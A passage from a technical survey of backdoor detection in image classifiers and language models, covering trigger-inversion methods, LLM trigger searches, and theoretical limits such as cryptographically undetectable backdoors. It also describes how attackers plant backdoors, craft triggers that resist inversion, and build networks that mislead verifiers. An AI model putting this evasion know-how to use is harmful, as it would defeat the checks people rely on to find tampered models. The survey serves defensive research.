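K-Arm can also drop most arms before it optimises anything. Poisoned training images still show their original contents, so the network learns to associate those contents weakly with the target label and gives it a fairly high score even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a label only if its score is in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images. This reduced 1,000 labels to 20 on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the networks from TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, it reduced the average scan from 1,773 to 138 seconds, while accuracy fell only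 from 79% to 78%. Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per network.

A longer search doesn't necessarily give a more accurate verdict. Neural Cleanse could finish its search in the first TrojAI round, but it classified only 72% of the networks correctly, compared with 90% for K-Arm. Shen and colleagues explain that exhaustive optimisation keeps shrinking the triggers for harmless labels until some natural triggers are as small as planted ones. K-Arm therefore also searches in the opposite direction, from the target label back to the original one, and compares the sizes of the two triggers. With this comparison, accuracy in the later rounds rose from 78% to 89%.

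### A loss with fewer local minima

K-Arm changes the order of the searches, but each search still uses the mask and pattern from Neural Cleanse. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trace many of the local minima in this search to the multiplication of the mask by the pattern. In the expression (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, a change in the pattern Δ affects the image x in proportion to the mask m, and a change in the mask affects it in proportion to Δ − x. The gradient at a pixel therefore gives almost no information about which colour would help if the mask is close to zero there, and almost none about whether to include the pixel if the pattern happens to match the image.

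The result is often a faint pattern spread over much of the image. In one clean network trained on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's trigger for turning planes into dogs changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of images. Many of the changed pixels moved less than a tenth of the way to the pattern's colour. These faint changes were necessary, because the success rate began to fall quickly once Tao and colleagues had removed all but about 150 of them.

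Their method has no mask. Each colour value of a pixel gets two variables, b_p for brightening and b_n for darkening, and the new value is

x + ½(tanh(b_p) + 1)·255 − ½(tanh(b_n) + 1)·255,

cut off at 0 and 255. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When b_p is strongly negative, the brightening is almost zero and stays there if b_p changes a little, so a pixel can settle at "no change". With a single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" would lie on the steepest part of the curve, where pixels rarely settle. A penalty based on the same curves limits the number of changed pixels. The method adds to the image instead of overwriting it, but a change of 255 has the same effect as overwriting, since it turns any value into pure black or white.

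For planes and dogs, this method found a trigger of 39 pixels that worked on 83% of images. Tao and colleagues also tested eight pairs of labels on a clean ImageNet network. Neural Cleanse's triggers changed more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and worked on 42% of unseen images on average. The new method's triggers changed between 432 and 822 pixels and worked on 62%, and each search took about four minutes instead of nine. So a search that fails with one loss can succeed with another on the same network and images.

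### Triggers that change the whole image

Some attackers use a photo filter or a slight warping of the image as the trigger. Both change nearly every pixel, by different amounts in different images, so no fixed mask and pattern can describe them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, look for such triggers inside the network. They observed that when a trigger is present, a small group of neurons takes nearly the same values whatever else the image shows.

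Their tool, FeatureRE, splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer (a layer that applies small filters across the image). It trains a second neural network to redraw images with the trigger in them, and searches for a mask that picks out the group of neurons. To test a candidate, it averages these neurons' values on the redrawn images, substitutes the averages for the same neurons' values on ordinary images, and checks whether the rest of the classifier outputs the target label. The redrawn images must stay close to the originals, and the chosen neurons must vary little from image to image and make up at most 5% of the layer. FeatureRE flags the label if the trigger's success rate exceeds 80%.

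K-Arm detected none of 20 CIFAR-10 networks poisoned with a photo filter. FeatureRE detected 18, with one false alarm among 20 clean networks. When the trigger was an ordinary patch, both methods detected all 20 poisoned networks, and K-Arm had no false alarms.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extend the mask and pattern to other ways of representing an image. A function φ converts the image into another representation, the search stamps a pattern there, and the inverse function converts the result back into pixels:

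x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ).

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN trains two neural networks, one for φ and one for its inverse, while it searches for the mask and pattern. The table shows how often the recovered triggers worked on unseen CIFAR-10 images. The planted triggers in the backdoored networks worked more than 95% of the time.

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN |
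|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 92.40% | 89.47% | 99.61% |
| Photo filter ("Kelvin") | 67.46% | 63.54% | 94.57% |
| Warping | 61.90% | 62.50% | 99.95% |
| Fewer colour levels | 55.83% | 59.84% | 99.33% |

The two older methods found patterns that worked on more than half the images even when the planted trigger wasn't a patch. Similarly, Tao and colleagues' search exposed four networks with warping triggers that Neural Cleanse had passed as clean. The search apparently succeeded because the networks had picked up simple features, such as curly lines, during poisoning.

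A search that can change the whole image needs strict limits, or it might just add the target object. UNICORN requires the altered image to look similar to the original. It also requires that the neurons responding to the trigger produce the target label when combined with neuron values from other images. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed the second requirement on one type of network, the average success rate fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

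### Searching over words

All these methods take small steps, which are not possible in text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. A pixel's value can change slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, but tokens with neighbouring numbers, such as 4,512 and 4,513, may be unrelated. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an optimiser can compute a gradient for that list. But a small step along the gradient produces a list that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token will usually undo the step, and a step large enough to reach another token may go beyond the region where the gradient is accurate.

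The gradient can still suggest which tokens to try. *Patronus* (2025) uses HotFlip, which estimates from the gradient how much each possible replacement would reduce the loss. Other methods optimise embeddings directly, or blends of several tokens, and then have to convert the result back into words. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) abandoned gradients for choosing tokens and built up the trigger one token at a time. Their more developed method, presented in *CSO-LLM* (2026), treats the language model as a classifier that answers with one of a few fixed labels.

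Many words push the answer towards the target label simply because of what they mean, which complicates any such search. Image patches rarely cause this problem. Li and colleagues poisoned a small model that judges film reviews, so that adding "Tell me seriously." to a negative review makes the model call it positive. They scored every token by M, the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label when the token follows a review. A lower score means the token favours the target label more. "Effective" had the lowest score, 0.241. "Seriously", from the real trigger, scored 0.798 and came 830th out of about 30,000.

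They therefore add a penalty, C, for tokens that act through their meaning. C compares the direction in which the candidate shifts a review's internal representation with the direction that would lead to a genuine review of the target class. It is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A word of praise moves the representation towards real positive reviews, whereas the planted trigger changes the answer mostly in another way.

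The full score is J = M + λC. With λ = 50, "Effective" (C = 0.327) scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and drops to 2,354th place. "Seriously" (C = 0.100) scores 5.8 and rises from 830th place to second.

For each possible target label, the search then proceeds as follows:

1. Score every single token and keep the best 20.
2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of these 20, trying different orders, and keep the best 20 of the longer sequences.
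3. Repeat until an extra token improves the score by less than 5%, then return the best sequences from the previous length.

A vocabulary of 58,000 English tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁴ sequences of three tokens. The greedy search scores about 5.9 million sequences per label to reach that length, according to Li and colleagues' formula. It can miss a trigger whose tokens have no effect separately, because none of them would appear on the first list of 20.

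Li and colleagues choose λ and the layer for the comparison by planting their own trigger in copies of the suspect model and picking the settings that reveal it. This method doesn't need a clean reference model, which a user who suspects a backdoor is unlikely to have.

The test used ten poisoned copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, used here to sort questions into seven topics. The trigger "Tell me seriously" has three tokens, so there were 30 tokens to recover. The search found all 30 when the poisoned examples had false labels, and 25 when the attacker had added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class. Without the penalty, it found 8 and 5 respectively. The best of the four competing methods found 8 in one setting and none in the other. When the trigger was the single rare token "mb", the search found it every time, with or without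 the penalty.

The penalty matters even more for detection. The search raised a false alarm on one of ten clean models with the penalty and on all ten without it, because ordinary words always provide a convincing false trigger.

The search took 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only two labels. A version that optimises embeddings took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but the embeddings it finds may not match any words.

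### Models that write free text

A chatbot has no list of target labels to try, so a search has to find both the trigger and the response it produces. One method in TrojAI's final report optimises a 10-token trigger and a 20-token response together. Its detection score is the share of harmless prompts that produce the recovered response when the recovered trigger is inserted.

Microsoft's scanner, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), avoids some of this search because language models can reproduce parts of their training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner samples text from the model, collects recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*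 (2026), the scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test in which the backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. This trigger is defined by subject and tone and has no fixed wording. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

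*BadLLM-TG* (2026) replaces the optimiser with a language model that proposes triggers and is told after each attempt how well the suspect model responded. In one example, the language model found the planted trigger "cf" in a dialogue of 3,607 tokens. Retraining the suspect models on texts containing the proposed triggers cut the attacks' average success rate by 76.2%, although a trigger can be useful for retraining without matching the planted one.

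*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a statistic from the suspect model's weights, without running the model, to identify the most suspicious token in the vocabulary. That token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, but in none of 16 cases where the attacker had arranged the weight changes to mislead the scan.

### Why searches fail

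The optimiser can still get stuck in local minima, even with a good scheduler and a smooth loss. In about 10% of the poisoned networks that Shen and colleagues followed, the true target label never became the label with the smallest trigger. Restarting from other random patterns gives the optimiser more chances to find the trigger.

A search can also look for the wrong kind of trigger. CSO-LLM penalises words associated with the target label, on the assumption that the attacker avoids them. When Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for positive reviews, the search detected none of the ten poisoned models, although it detected all ten with "magnificent" alone. Training on the longer trigger had also made 20 other words of praise work as triggers, with a median success rate of 42%. An attacker who knows the search method can also train a network so that its planted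 trigger is hard to invert.

The number of images matters because a trigger that works on the images used in the search may fail on others. If the search used only image 2 from the linear example, the grey patch would already bring Pham and Sun's loss to zero. The search would stop there, even though the patch works on only one of the five images. FeatureRE adjusts a whole neural network, which gives it more room to overfit, and it became much less accurate with fewer than 10 clean images per label.

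Using more images reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. Tao and colleagues aimed for 90% success on the images used for the search. On unseen images, their triggers worked 78% of the time for CIFAR-10 (100 search images) and 62% of the time for ImageNet (50 search images).

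## What theory says proof and search can settle

Some UNKNOWN verdicts come from loose bounds or a badly chosen loss, and better tools will remove them. Others may be unavoidable because the question itself is hard.

### Why triggers are harder than single images

A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether some small change to a given photograph alters its label is an NP question, because the altered photograph is the proof. Robustness verifiers answer the opposite question, whether the photograph keeps its label under every small change. That question belongs to co-NP, where every "no" answer has a short proof.

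The trigger question is whether there exists a patch such that, for all inputs carrying it, the network outputs the target label. Even for a given patch, checking that it works on every possible input is a co-NP problem. Problems of this form make up Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further alternation between "there exists" and "for all" adds a level, and most researchers believe that every level contains problems that are not in the level below.

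Wurm proved that the trigger question is complete for the second level if the network uses ReLU and the patch pixels come from a finite list of values. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so a fast method for deciding whether a trigger exists would give a fast method for all of them.

### From a logic puzzle to a network

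Wurm's proof translates a puzzle that theorists already knew to be complete for this level. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each joining up to three conditions on true-or-false variables with "or". A player sets some of the variables, and an opponent then sets the rest. The question is whether the player can stop the opponent from making every clause true.

In a made-up case with two clauses, "u or v" and "u or not v", the player sets u and the opponent sets v. The player wins by making u false, because no value of v then makes both clauses true. If the player makes u true, both clauses are true and the opponent wins.

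The translation gives each variable one input pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes a truth value for each condition, adds the values within each clause, and caps each sum at 1. The first output score is the total of these capped sums. The second score, for the target label, is a constant equal to the number of clauses minus 0.5. In the example, this constant is 1.5, the patch is the pixel u, and the rest of the image is the pixel v.

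With the patch u = 0, the first score never exceeds 1, so the network outputs the target label on every input. Grey values of v don't help the opponent. The truth value of "v" rises from 0 at v = 0.5 to 1 at v = 1, and that of "not v" falls from 1 at v = 0 to 0 at v = 0.5, so at v = 0.75 the two add up to only 0.5. With the patch u = 1, the first score is always 2, so the network never outputs the target label. In general, a trigger exists exactly when the player can win. The network needs only 4n + 2m + 2 neurons for n variables and m clauses, so the translation is fast.

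### What the theorem means for verifiers

Wurm points out that unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no tool can correctly settle every trigger question by calling a robustness verifier a polynomial number of times. Such a tool could solve every problem on the hierarchy's second level, so the levels above it would contain nothing new. In this sense, finding triggers is harder than certifying robustness.

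A tool could call the verifier once for every possible patch, but the number of possible patches grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the patch. The theorem depends on this growth, because larger puzzles need larger patches. There are 4.7 × 10²¹ possible three-by-three patches however large the network is, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking them all with a fixed number of verifier calls, though that is far too many calls to make in practice.

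The theorem also requires success on every input in a region, and in the proof this region contains every possible combination of pixel values. Most of these would look like noise. Each draw in Pham and Sun's procedure poses an easier problem, which is to decide whether there is one patch that works on five or ten given images. Running the network on those images is enough to check a guessed patch, so this problem is in NP, one level lower than the theorem's. It stays in NP when success is measured as a rate on a fixed test set. Measuring the rate over a whole region would mean counting inputs, and Wurm leaves the complexity of such counting problems open.

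Finally, the theorem concerns only the worst case, so many instances may still be easy. Wurm's proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, and a network trained on photographs may be nothing like them. The linear classifier in the previous section was an easy instance, because the signs of four weights gave the best patch immediately.

### Why the list of pixel values must be finite

If the patch may take any real value, the player in the puzzle can avoid choosing between true and false by setting u = 0.5, which makes the truth values of "u" and "not u" both zero. Wurm's example has a single clause, "u or not u", which is true for either setting, so the player can't win the puzzle by choosing true or false. The patches u = 0 and u = 1 both give a first score of 1, which beats the target label's constant score of 0.5. The patch u = 0.5 gives a first score of 0, so the target label wins.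 The network therefore has a trigger, but only a grey one.

The translation therefore fails for real-valued patches. Wurm shows that the real-valued problem is still in the second level, but it is an open question whether the problem is complete for that level or easier.

Wurm also suggests that this gap may explain why gradient searches report triggers that nobody planted, since they move through values that no real patch can take. For ordinary images, the gap seems unlikely to explain much. With 256 grey levels, a pixel can have the value 128/255, or about 0.502, and the network in Wurm's example still outputs the target label at that value. A user can test the explanation by rounding the recovered patch to permitted values and measuring its success rate again.

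### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography gives a different kind of limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a malicious trainer who delivers a classifier with two labels and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the label of any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing whether a network came from the malicious trainer or an honest one. They prove two main results:

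- If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that nobody can efficiently detect by running the network on inputs of their choice.
- If certain problems about lattices are hard in the worst case, a training method called random Fourier features has a backdoored counterpart that nobody can efficiently detect even with all the weights and the training data.

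"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently, given certain cryptographic assumptions. If secure digital signatures exist, a backdoor can be added to any classifier so that no efficient test can detect it by querying the model. If the learning with errors problem is hard, a model trained on random Fourier features can hide a backdoor even from someone who can inspect its weights and training data. Much of modern cryptography relies on these two assumptions. The paper proves a result like the second for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, assuming that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

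These results also limit certification. Suppose an honest training method always produced networks without adversarial examples, and a malicious trainer could imitate it undetectably. Every input to the imitation has an adversarial example, so a correct certifier must return UNKNOWN for it. If the certifier is also efficient, it can't distinguish the imitation from the honest networks, so it must return UNKNOWN for nearly all of those too, even though they are safe.

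Goldwasser and colleagues' result for someone who has the weights covers only networks with one hidden layer, and they call it a proof of concept. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the earlier work doesn't show how much advantage the key gives. For the network with random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a class of deep networks can contain backdoors that even unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect, but those backdoors make very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

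Wurm's theorem and the cryptographic results don't imply each other. A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on almost every network people train, so Wurm's theorem doesn't give an attacker a way to hide a backdoor. A family of well-hidden backdoors also doesn't show which level of the hierarchy the general trigger question belongs to. "Clean" has a different meaning in each case, since Wurm asks whether a network has a trigger, while Goldwasser and colleagues ask which trainer produced it.

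Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that ordinary poisoning cannot hide a backdoor this well from a defender who has enough examples of it. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers can then run the same training and get a network that recognises triggers equally well. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker's network to learn.

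Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance. The argument assumes the defender already has labelled triggers, which someone with only a suspicious network usually lacks. The proof covers only reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor or finding a single trigger.

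### How many queries a search needs

A defender can show that a network has a trigger without finding the planted one. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, call this task functional recovery. The defender succeeds by returning any candidate whose success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Recovering the planted trigger is stricter, since other patterns may work just as well.

Hwang and Seok ask how many queries functional recovery takes if each query stamps one candidate on an image and returns the network's label. The defender has unlimited computing power and knows the network is one of H possibilities, but not which one. Hwang and Seok built two families of H networks, with exactly one working trigger per network from a public list of H candidates. Every candidate has the same success rate on corresponding networks in the two families. Each query also returns each label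 equally often if the network is picked at random.

The families still differ greatly in how many queries they require, because the labels returned by failed triggers can reveal more in one family than in the other. In the fast family, a well-chosen failed trigger reveals one binary digit of the network's number, so each query can halve the main group of possibilities. In the slow family, a query may rule out only one network from a hard group. The table gives the smallest number of queries that always suffices.

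| Possible networks, H | Fast family | Slow family | Either family, yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

From H = 24 onwards, the fast family needs log₂(2H/3) queries and the slow family needs H/3 − 1. If the defender learns only whether the target label appeared, each query tests a single candidate, and both families need H − 1 queries. Allowing a fixed chance of failure doesn't change these growth rates.

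In another version, every network has two working triggers and shares each with another network, so the defender can stop before identifying the network. For H = 48, the three numbers in the last row fall to 4, 8 and 23. Functional recovery is easier here than identifying the network, but the gap between the families remains.

Hwang and Seok also trained real image classifiers to behave like both families for all three values of H, using 4×4 patches on CIFAR-10. All 6,048 query responses matched the design, and every intended trigger worked on at least 99.97% of the test images. The candidates' success rates therefore don't determine how hard a search will be. The numbers apply to a defender who sees only labels and has a short list of candidates. A defender with the weights can compute gradients, which provide far more information per step.

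### Whether a planted pattern differs from a natural feature

Finding a working trigger doesn't show whether anyone planted it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that even the full training data can't settle this without assumptions about what clean data look like. An attacker could produce the same collection of pictures that honest photographers might have taken. A detector given only those pictures must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

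The researchers support the argument with examples. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained network towards "cat". In another, nobody altered the training data, but adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make the network output "tennis ball".

The examples make the argument plausible but don't prove it. Khaddaj and colleagues call the pictures with pasted hats "at least somewhat" realistic and suggest that more careful editing could make them look unaltered even to a person. "Tennis ball" is also a reasonable label for a picture that contains one, which makes that example a weak comparison for a meaningless square that forces the same label.

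In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that if the data can take infinitely many values, no detector works for all data distributions. For every detector, there is some clean distribution and some sufficiently different poisoned distribution on which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even if the detector has the training set and complete knowledge of the clean data's distribution, which is more than any real detector has.

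If the number of possible values is finite, the minimum training set the detector needs grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST images. If the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by a tenth and the detector may be wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives a minimum of more than 10⁹⁴³ training images.

This minimum disappears if clean and poisoned data never overlap. The bright pixel in the dark corner of an MNIST digit nearly meets this condition, so someone with the training set and a good knowledge of ordinary digits can detect it. A hat on a cat is harder to detect as a trigger because real cats sometimes wear hats. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument therefore holds for a detector that must handle any data and any attack, but not for every particular attack. Someone who has only the finished network has less information than Pichler and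 colleagues' detector, so the impossibility result applies to them too, but the favourable result may not.

Practical detectors therefore need assumptions. Neural Cleanse assumes that a planted trigger is unusually small, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the network's output on examples that have it.

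They checked this assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each on random halves of the data. They measured how often the estimated strength ranked a poisoned image above a clean one. In seven versions, the figure was between 97.0% and 99.9%, but in the eighth it was 60.9%. Each half of the eighth version still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made little difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was almost zero. Training on random 30% samples instead raised the figure to 99.34%.

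A natural feature could be stronger than the planted trigger, and the method would then flag the natural feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because such a feature would make a better trigger than the planted one. That is sensible if the concern is the network's behaviour, but it doesn't tell an investigator whether anyone tampered with the data. Tests for telling planted triggers from natural ones rely on further assumptions.

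### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that a user runs. A verifier analyses an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, rounding down. Working from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

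Verifiers that allow for rounding in their own calculations produce bounds that contain the outputs of the idealised network. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds can still miss the output of the deployed network, which may add the same numbers in a different order or at a different precision. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from run to run.

An attacker can exploit these differences. Szász and colleagues built networks that change their behaviour in a particular computing environment, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. The hidden behaviour depends on the environment, so it needs no trigger in the input.

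A certificate would have to cover the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding errors, as a possible alternative. A search run on the deployed network avoids this problem because any trigger it finds has already worked there.

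## Laboratory experiments on networks with a known history

A search on a downloaded network can't show where a trigger came from. Researchers who train their own networks know which images they used, so if a search finds a trigger in a clean network, they know nobody planted it. The drawback is that many of the networks in these experiments are tiny.

### Proofs on 51 clean networks

Pham and Sun collected 51 networks trained on unaltered MNIST digits. Of these, 45 were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. Fifteen of the small networks used ReLU, and the rest used an S-shaped function, either sigmoid or tanh. The other six networks were larger. Three were ordinary ReLU networks, the widest with 1,024 neurons per layer, and three were convolutional networks with the same structure. Two of the convolutional networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples.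 All but two of the 51 networks labelled at least 90% of digits correctly.

The first experiment left out the statistical test and made one large draw for each network and target label, consisting of the eligible images among the first 100 test images. The procedure then tried to prove that no three-by-three patch, at any position, could make the network assign the target label to all of these images. It succeeded for 455 of the 510 network-label pairs (89%), and the successes included all six larger networks.

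These proofs exclude only triggers that work on every image in the draw. With about 85 eligible images, a trigger with a 90% success rate would usually fail on eight or nine, and the chance of it working on all of them is about 1 in 8,000. A network that passed could therefore still contain such a trigger.

For the other 55 pairs, the procedure found neither a proof nor a trigger. Tanh networks passed less often than the others, probably because the bounds for tanh are less precise. They also took about ten times as long, since the procedure had to check more images at more positions.

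Pham and Sun included the specially trained convolutional networks to test whether resistance to adversarial examples also protects against backdoors. The ordinary convolutional network passed too, so the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

### The full procedure on six networks

The full procedure, with its repeated draws of 5 or 10 images, was too slow to run on all 51 networks, so Pham and Sun chose six, two for each activation function (ReLU, sigmoid and tanh). One network in each pair had three hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the other had five layers of 50. They tested each network with every combination of two values of K, two required success rates and ten target labels, for 240 runs in total. Runs were limited to two hours on the smaller networks and ten hours on the larger ones.

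The best results came at a required success rate of 0.9 with K = 5. Both ReLU networks and the smaller sigmoid network were SAFE for all ten labels, and the larger sigmoid network was SAFE for nine. At a required rate of 0.8, a SAFE verdict needs a higher share of successful draws, and more runs reached the time limit. Every run on the larger tanh network reached the limit in all four settings, so the experiment established nothing about that network's triggers.

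Contrary to the trend, the smaller sigmoid network at 0.8 passed for more labels with K = 10 than with K = 5. Pham and Sun suggest that spurious triggers left many draws of five images undecided, and that the statistical test then reached neither verdict before time ran out.

### Two triggers in a clean network

Surprisingly, the optimiser found working triggers in the smaller tanh network, Tanh_3_10, which had been trained only on clean digits. At a required success rate of 0.8, it found one for target label 2 and another for target label 5. Tanh_3_10 labels at least 90% of the 10,000 test images correctly, which leaves roughly 8,000 or more eligible images for each target label. Each trigger must therefore have changed the label of more than 6,000 images by overwriting nine of the 784 pixels in each image.

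Pham and Sun don't give the exact success rates or show the patterns. They report no trigger at a required rate of 0.9, so the two they found probably work on 80% to 90% of images. In their introduction, they mention triggers in "some of the supposedly benign networks", but Tanh_3_10 is the only one they name.

The running times suggest that the other labels of Tanh_3_10 were also unsafe, or at least that the procedure couldn't prove them safe. Lowering the required rate from 0.9 to 0.8 never shortened the average run on the other five networks. On Tanh_3_10, it cut the average from 114 to 51 minutes with K = 5, and from 105 to 26 minutes with K = 10. A run stops early when it finds a good enough trigger, but two labels out of ten can't account for the drop. With K = 10, the test can return UNKNOWN after as few as 25 failed draws, while a SAFE verdict takes at least 206 draws, so many of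 the other labels probably ended as UNKNOWN.

Pham and Sun tentatively attribute this result to the fairly low required rate of 0.8 and to universal adversarial perturbations, which also exist in unpoisoned networks. They report no test of this explanation. One could train more networks with the same layout from different random starting weights and see whether triggers for 2 and 5 appear again. They also suggest that robust training might improve such a network, but they don't report trying it on Tanh_3_10.

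Other results are weak evidence that some digits are easier targets. On the smaller ReLU network, labels 2 and 5 also needed more draws than any others for a SAFE verdict at 0.9 and K = 5. The trigger that Sun and colleagues found with VPN on clean networks also targeted the digit 2. With so few networks, this could be a coincidence.

### A control with planted squares

To check that their optimiser could find triggers, Pham and Sun trained another 45 networks with the same layouts as the small ones, this time on data poisoned with a white three-by-three square in one corner. The optimiser found a trigger in 33 of them, taking 50 seconds on average, and each trigger it found was exactly the planted square.

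Pham and Sun did not run the search on the other 12 networks, because the poisoning had failed. Some of these networks gave every image the target label, with or without the square. In the rest, the square produced the target label on fewer than 80% of eligible images.

The 33 successes came under favourable conditions. Before each search, Pham and Sun removed every image on which the planted square didn't work, so a perfect solution was certain to exist. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't filter images this way. A white square may also be unusually easy to recover exactly, because all nine pixels have their maximum value and an optimiser that keeps brightening them will stop at that limit. A square with a pattern of greys would have been a harder test.

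The control therefore shows that the optimiser can find a perfect trigger when one exists. The triggers in Tanh_3_10 were imperfect, and the control does not measure how many imperfect triggers the search misses.

### Telling clean networks from poisoned ones by trigger size

Neural Cleanse finds a trigger for every label even in a clean network, so it flags a network only if one of those triggers is unusually small. Wang and colleagues tested it on six poisoned networks and a clean counterpart of each. They poisoned four themselves, using white squares that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from the researchers who had invented a different attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 in all six poisoned networks and below the threshold of 2 in all six clean ones. The sample was small, however, and a test that wrongly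 flagged 39% of clean networks would still clear all six about one time in twenty.

On a traffic-sign network with 32×32-pixel images, the comparison no longer singled out the planted square once it was larger than 14×14 pixels. The comparison also became unreliable when more than 8 of the network's 43 labels had planted triggers, although the search still recovered the right trigger for each of those labels.

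Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) found in *DeBackdoor* that large patches cause a different problem on clean digit networks. Their method needs no gradients and only runs the network on chosen inputs. It starts with a random patch and repeatedly makes a small random change to its pixels, shape or position. It keeps changes that improve a smoothed version of the success rate. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that make the patch worse, which helps it escape local minima.

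The experiments tested the search on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, with 125 clean and 62 poisoned networks for each dataset and type of trigger. The scores for patches separated clean from poisoned networks perfectly on colour photographs and traffic signs, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.0. On MNIST digits, the area was 0.9. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

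The contest's digit networks had planted patches as large as 10×10 pixels. When the search could use patches of that size, it found some that worked nearly 100% of the time on clean networks. These mostly lay over the digit in the middle of the image, which Popovic and colleagues say amounts to rewriting it. On poisoned digit networks, the search identified the right target label 94.4% of the time, and all its mistakes involved label 8. Popovic and colleagues attribute these mistakes to how easily other digits can be altered to share the features of an 8. On clean networks trained on other data, the search also favoured particular labels, including one of the 100 labels in CIFAR-100.

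This result is less surprising than the one for Tanh_3_10. A 10×10 patch has 100 pixels, eleven times as many as a 3×3 patch, and covers a quarter of the 20×20 box that contains an MNIST digit. If the patch looks like an 8, "8" is a reasonable answer. Asking people to read the stamped images would show whether it does, but Popovic and colleagues don't report doing this.

They also describe any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. By that standard, the search correctly flagged the clean digit networks, because the patches worked. The contest counted these detections as errors because nobody had poisoned the networks.

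### Unplanted triggers in poisoned networks

A poisoned network may also respond to patterns that its attacker never used (alternative triggers). Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, constructed such triggers partly by hand. They first applied randomised smoothing to the suspect classifier, using a denoising network to clean up each noisy copy of the image. Adversarial examples computed for this smoothed classifier often contained visible blotches of colour. A person then chose a blotch and either cut it out or made a plain square of the same colour. The resulting 30×30-pixel patch served as a trigger for the original classifier.

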